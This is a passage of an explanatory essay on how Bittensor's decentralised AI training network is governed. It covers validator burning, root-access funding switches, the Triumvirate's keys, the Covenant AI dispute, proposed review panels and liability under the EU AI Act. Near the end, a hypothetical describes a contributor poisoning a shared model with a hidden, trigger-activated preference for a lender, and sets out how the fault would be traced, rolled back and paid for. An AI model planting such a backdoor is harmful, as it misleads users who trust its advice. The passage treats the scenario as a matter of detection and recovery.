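Validators can cut off pay to a subnet's miners by giving the whole score to the subnet owner's account. The chain then destroys the miners' pay, which Bittensor calls burning. Bittensor's *Subnet Code of Conduct (Draft)* (2026) describes this as the way validators have always enforced standards. If validators with enough stake take part, the others have to join in or lose income. In the earlier example, Finn has 55% of the stake and could do this alone.

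The draft code recommends warning the owner first, publishing the evidence, declaring conflicts of interest and letting the owner request a new review after fixing the problem. But the code is unofficial, and there is no decision yet on where people should report violations.

Burning also takes money from honest miners, and it often isn't a penalty. Gaspar reports in *State of Bittensor* that 67 of 128 subnets were burning at least 99% of their miners' rewards on 16 April 2026. Under the rules at the time, burning could increase a subnet's funding, because it left miners with fewer tokens to sell. Anyone can see the burning on the blockchain, but not whether it is a punishment, a safety measure or a business decision.

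Crucible Labs, which runs a validator, sets out a more specific procedure in *Dealing with Subnet Exploits*. Whoever reports an exploit has to supply evidence, and the subnet's owner investigates. If the owner confirms the problem, they announce it and pause registration, which Crucible Labs says stops payments to everyone on the subnet. The owner then fixes the fault, documents the fix and reopens. If the owner dismisses a credible report and doesn't pause registration, Crucible Labs withdraws its scores until the owner investigates and shares the findings. This procedure is sensible when someone is draining money from a subnet, but none of its steps removes what an exploit has already put into a model.

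People with root access, the highest level of control over the chain, can also turn each subnet's funding on or off. According to Bittensor's *subnet_emission_enabled*, a new subnet gets no share of newly issued TAO until someone with root access turns its funding on. Turning it off stops TAO from flowing into the subnet's market. Miners and validators are still paid in the subnet's own token, but it may be worth less.

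The Opentensor Foundation stopped the whole chain in July 2024, after a malicious software package let a thief drain about $8 million from users' wallets. The foundation noticed 20 minutes after the theft began and halted transactions 15 minutes later, according to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem*. Halting the chain protects money, but it wouldn't remove a bad update from the copies of the model on contributors' machines.

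### Three keys

Three developers appointed by the Opentensor Foundation, called the Triumvirate, have root access to Bittensor. Any two of them can approve an upgrade or another privileged action. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, token holders can't vote on these decisions, and an earlier senate of large stakeholders no longer exists.

Contributors can check what the keyholders install. RaoFoundation's *Runtime 452 (proposed)*, the notice for an August 2026 upgrade, explains that an automated system submits the upgrade, which runs only once the Triumvirate has also approved it. Anyone can build the software from the public code and compare it byte for byte with the proposed version. This would expose keyholders who tried to install something other than the published code, but people who object to the published code can't block it.

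### Covenant AI's exit

Covenant AI announced on 9 April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, had co-written the Gauntlet paper with Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves and others. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare accused Steeves of effectively controlling the Triumvirate and changing the network whenever he chose.

Dare also made four narrower allegations, which Steeves answered the next day. The table draws on The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

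| Dare's allegation | Steeves's answer | Common ground |
|---|---|---|
| Steeves suspended payments to Covenant AI's subnets | He had no power to do so. He sold some of the subnets' tokens because they weren't running, and this affected payments as any sale would | Steeves sold tokens |
| He took away the team's control over its own discussion channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting criticism, then restored the ability | Steeves intervened |
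| He declared the company's infrastructure obsolete | He didn't know what this meant, and Dare had closed the channels himself | None |
| He timed large token sales to put pressure on the company | The sales were under 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and he was free to sell | The sales were visible to everyone |

The payment rules partly support Steeves's first answer. Gaspar explains that a subnet's funding at the time depended on how much people staked in it and withdrew from it. But the formula averaged these flows over roughly 87 days, so a small sale should normally have had a gradual effect. Without the payment records for those subnets, it is hard to say how much of any fall in funding the sale caused.

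The Block noted that Steeves didn't respond to the larger charge, that he controlled the Triumvirate. Bittensor's documents support a weaker version, since one foundation chose all three keyholders and nobody else had a vote. They don't show that one person told the keyholders what to do.

Dare's conduct also drew criticism. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* cites blockchain records of two transfers, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO (about $10 million in total), from the sale of Covenant AI's subnet tokens. TAO Daily says the transfers came within hours of the announcement, while CryptoSlate's *Bittensor sheds $900 million in market value as key AI developer exits* says the sale came before it. Gaspar reports that the subnets' token prices fell by as much as 40% almost immediately. The sale is a reason to question Dare's motives, but it isn't evidence about who controls the keys.

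Gaspar writes that Steeves dispelled many of the allegations. That is too generous, because a denial isn't proof. Gaspar also has a declared interest in Bittensor's popularity. The sales and the moderation change happened, but the two men disagree about whether they were punishment. A decision to stop paying for a faulty model could lead to the same argument unless whoever makes it records the reason at the time.

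### What has changed since

TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade. Here Are His Answers* presents a new rule on subnet ownership as the network's response to Covenant AI's exit. ("Const" is Steeves's nickname.) Arbos explains that since July 2026, people have been able to take over a subnet more than a year old by locking up its tokens. The longer the tokens stay locked, the more they count.

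Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) raised the requirement in August. A challenger now needs a score above 18% of the eligible tokens on a single account, and must also outscore the current owner. Under the published formula, someone who permanently locks 20% of the tokens needs about 99 days to pass 18%, while the owner's tokens count immediately. Of the 88 subnets old enough for a takeover, none had a challenger in the lead, and the median cost of a takeover was 3,915 TAO. The rule may eventually let a challenger replace a team that has abandoned its subnet, but it is far too slow to stop a bad training run and does not change the Triumvirate's power.

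In May, TAO Daily's *Bittensor Will Start Blocking Emissions on Bad-Actor Subnets Next Week* reported that the network would begin cutting off funding to subnets it judged abusive, case by case. Later that month unconst (2026), a developer on GitHub, submitted a test confirming that the funding switch required root access and that a subnet's owner could not use it. The network now openly has the kind of central control that Dare complained about, though this doesn't disprove Steeves's denial, which concerned his own powers in April.

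A plan to replace the Triumvirate's direct control was already under discussion before the dispute, according to TAO Daily's *Church of Rao Calls for Broader Community Input*. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) describes how it would work:

1. One of up to 20 approved proposers submits a change.
2. Two of the three Triumvirate members have to approve it within seven days.
3. Up to 32 reviewers then have about 24 hours to object, or up to two days if objections mount. Half the seats go to the accounts with the most stake, and half to the owners of the subnets with the highest token prices.
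4. The change takes effect automatically unless at least 51% object. If at least 75% approve, it takes effect immediately.

Once all 32 seats are filled, 17 reviewers could block a change and 24 could speed it up. Until then, the review adds no check.

Steeves said in May that the new system would arrive in the summer (TAO Daily, *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*). It still wasn't running in early August. Bittensor's *Releases*, which goes up to October 2026, doesn't mention a switch to it, so the three keyholders are probably still in charge.

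### Does correction need an authority?

Some faults are discovered only after the network has accepted an update. To repair one, all contributors have to return to the same earlier version, even those who object. Anyone with the power to force them to do so can also misuse it. A network where nobody has this power is more open, but it may be stuck with a faulty model while its members argue.

Public logs can't by themselves stop the authority from making a change, but they help a great deal in exposing secret changes, as the byte-for-byte comparison shows. They are less useful when everyone can see what happened and the argument is about why, as in the Covenant AI dispute.

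Delaying upgrades gives people time to read them, object or leave, but it also delays repairs. Bittensor's plan covers every action that needs root access, including an emergency stop unless the designers make an exception. A stop would need the Triumvirate's approval, and then either a 24-hour wait or quick agreement from three-quarters of the reviewers. By comparison, the foundation stopped the 2024 theft in 35 minutes. Publishing a security fix a day before it takes effect also shows attackers where the weakness is.

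Elected reviewers could represent contributors, but only if one person can't cast many votes. Bittensor's plan would fill panel seats based on stake and token prices instead of holding elections. No account could hold two seats in the same half of the panel, but one person may own several accounts. Half the reviewers would be subnet owners, voting on rules that affect their own income.

Separating the power to pause a model from the power to change it is a better answer, because pausing is usually less dangerous. Suppose a network appoints seven reviewers whose identities it has checked. Each has a 60% chance of being available within an hour and, independently, a 10% chance of being dishonest.

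| Reviewers needed | Chance that enough are available within an hour | Chance that enough are dishonest to act alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 7 | 98% | 15% |
| 5 of 7 | 42% | 0.02% |

The network could let any two reviewers pause training for three days, and require five to restore an old version of the model or install a new one. It would also have to limit repeated pauses, because two dishonest reviewers could otherwise halt training indefinitely. People could still contribute under a pseudonym without being eligible to become reviewers.

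People who reject the reviewers' decision can also fork the project, copying the code and the model and continuing under their own rules. Covenant AI's departure was similar. Gaspar points out that it is hard to take anonymous miners along, and a fork doesn't bring the original network's funding. Forking protects a minority from a bad authority, but it doesn't repair the original model, and it also lets people who prefer the faulty version keep training it.

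All these measures limit the authority, but the network still needs one. A network can let anyone contribute while restricting who chooses the official version, but the people who run it should acknowledge that this part is closed.

### Why published weights can't be recalled

Rollback works during training because contributors need to share one version to have their work accepted. Once the weights are public, people who download them don't need the network. The developers can publish a corrected version and a warning, but users have to notice and replace their copies. Some will have trained the faulty model further and may not want to start again, and others may prefer it because of the fault.

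A company that runs a model only on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once. A network could keep similar control by splitting the model as *Unextractable Protocol Models* proposes, though this would make outside scrutiny harder. A network that plans to publish its weights should do its most thorough testing before release, because it cannot replace the copies that others have downloaded.

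### From a bad update to repayment

Suppose a network trains in 21-minute rounds, accepts 17 updates per round and saves the full model every 50 rounds. One contributor plants a hidden preference for a particular lender.

| When | What happens | What the network must have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2,014 | The network accepts the bad update | The update, its sender, its arrival time and the version of the model it changed |
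| Round 2,590 | A tester finds that the model recommends the lender whenever a prompt mentions a certain town | The prompt, the answer, the model version and the settings |
| Round 2,600, 3.5 hours later | Two reviewers pause training and payments | Who ordered the pause, why, and when it expires |
| Next day | Tests trace the fault to round 2,014 | The saved copies and every combined update between them |
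| Day 3 | Investigators identify the sender | All 17 individual updates and the rule for combining them |
| Day 4 | Five reviewers restore the copy from round 2,000 | The decision, the evidence and a hash of the restored model |
| Day 10 | The network settles the payments | Past payments, withheld rewards, deposits and appeals |

Once the investigators know which prompts reveal the fault, they can find where it began by testing saved copies of the model, halving the range of rounds each time. There are 52 saved copies, so six tests narrow the search to 50 rounds. Gauntlet's designers stored the combined updates so that contributors could catch up from an old copy, and the investigators can use these records to rebuild the versions between saved copies. With six more tests, they can trace the fault to round 2,014. This works only if the fault remained detectable after it first appeared.

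To find the sender, the investigators rebuild the round 17 times, leaving out a different update each time. They can't do this if the network kept only the combined update. If each update is 2 GB, keeping all 17 updates from each of 600 rounds requires about 20 TB. An attacker who spread the change over many rounds would be harder to identify, because leaving out any one update would make little difference.

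Going back to round 2,000 discards 600 rounds, or almost nine days of training. The network can't simply add the honest updates back, because contributors calculated them for the faulty model. The honest contributors did the work requested of them, so they should keep their pay. If each accepted update earns $5, repeating the work costs 600 rounds × 17 updates × $5 = $51,000.

Bittensor added collateral for newly registered miners in July 2026. Suppose the network in this example holds a $500 deposit from the attacker and delays all payments by seven days, or 480 rounds. It can recover at most $500 + 480 × $5 = $2,900, less than 6% of the bill. A shared reserve is more realistic. The network would pay out $467,500 over a run of 5,500 rounds, so setting aside 11% would cover one incident of this size, though honest contributors would in effect be paying for the insurance.

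### Who answers for harm

If the network has already released the model, a borrower who followed the model's advice may also want compensation. The blockchain can identify the account that sent the bad update, but probably not a person to sue. Taking that account's deposit punishes the sender but doesn't necessarily compensate the borrower.

The European Union's AI Act puts the main duties for a general-purpose model on its provider. The provider is the person or organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, even for free. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission says that when a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually its coordinator, though it may be the consortium itself.

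Covenant AI ran the training of Covenant-72B and published the result, so it would be the most likely provider under this definition, however many strangers contributed. Naming a provider is much harder if the operator has left and anonymous token holders choose the next version. The AI Act also doesn't provide compensation for the borrower, who would have to rely on liability law and find someone able to pay.

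Steeves said in May that the Opentensor Foundation intended to dissolve once the network could govern itself. That would remove a central authority, but also one of the few identifiable organisations that someone harmed by the network could try to hold responsible.
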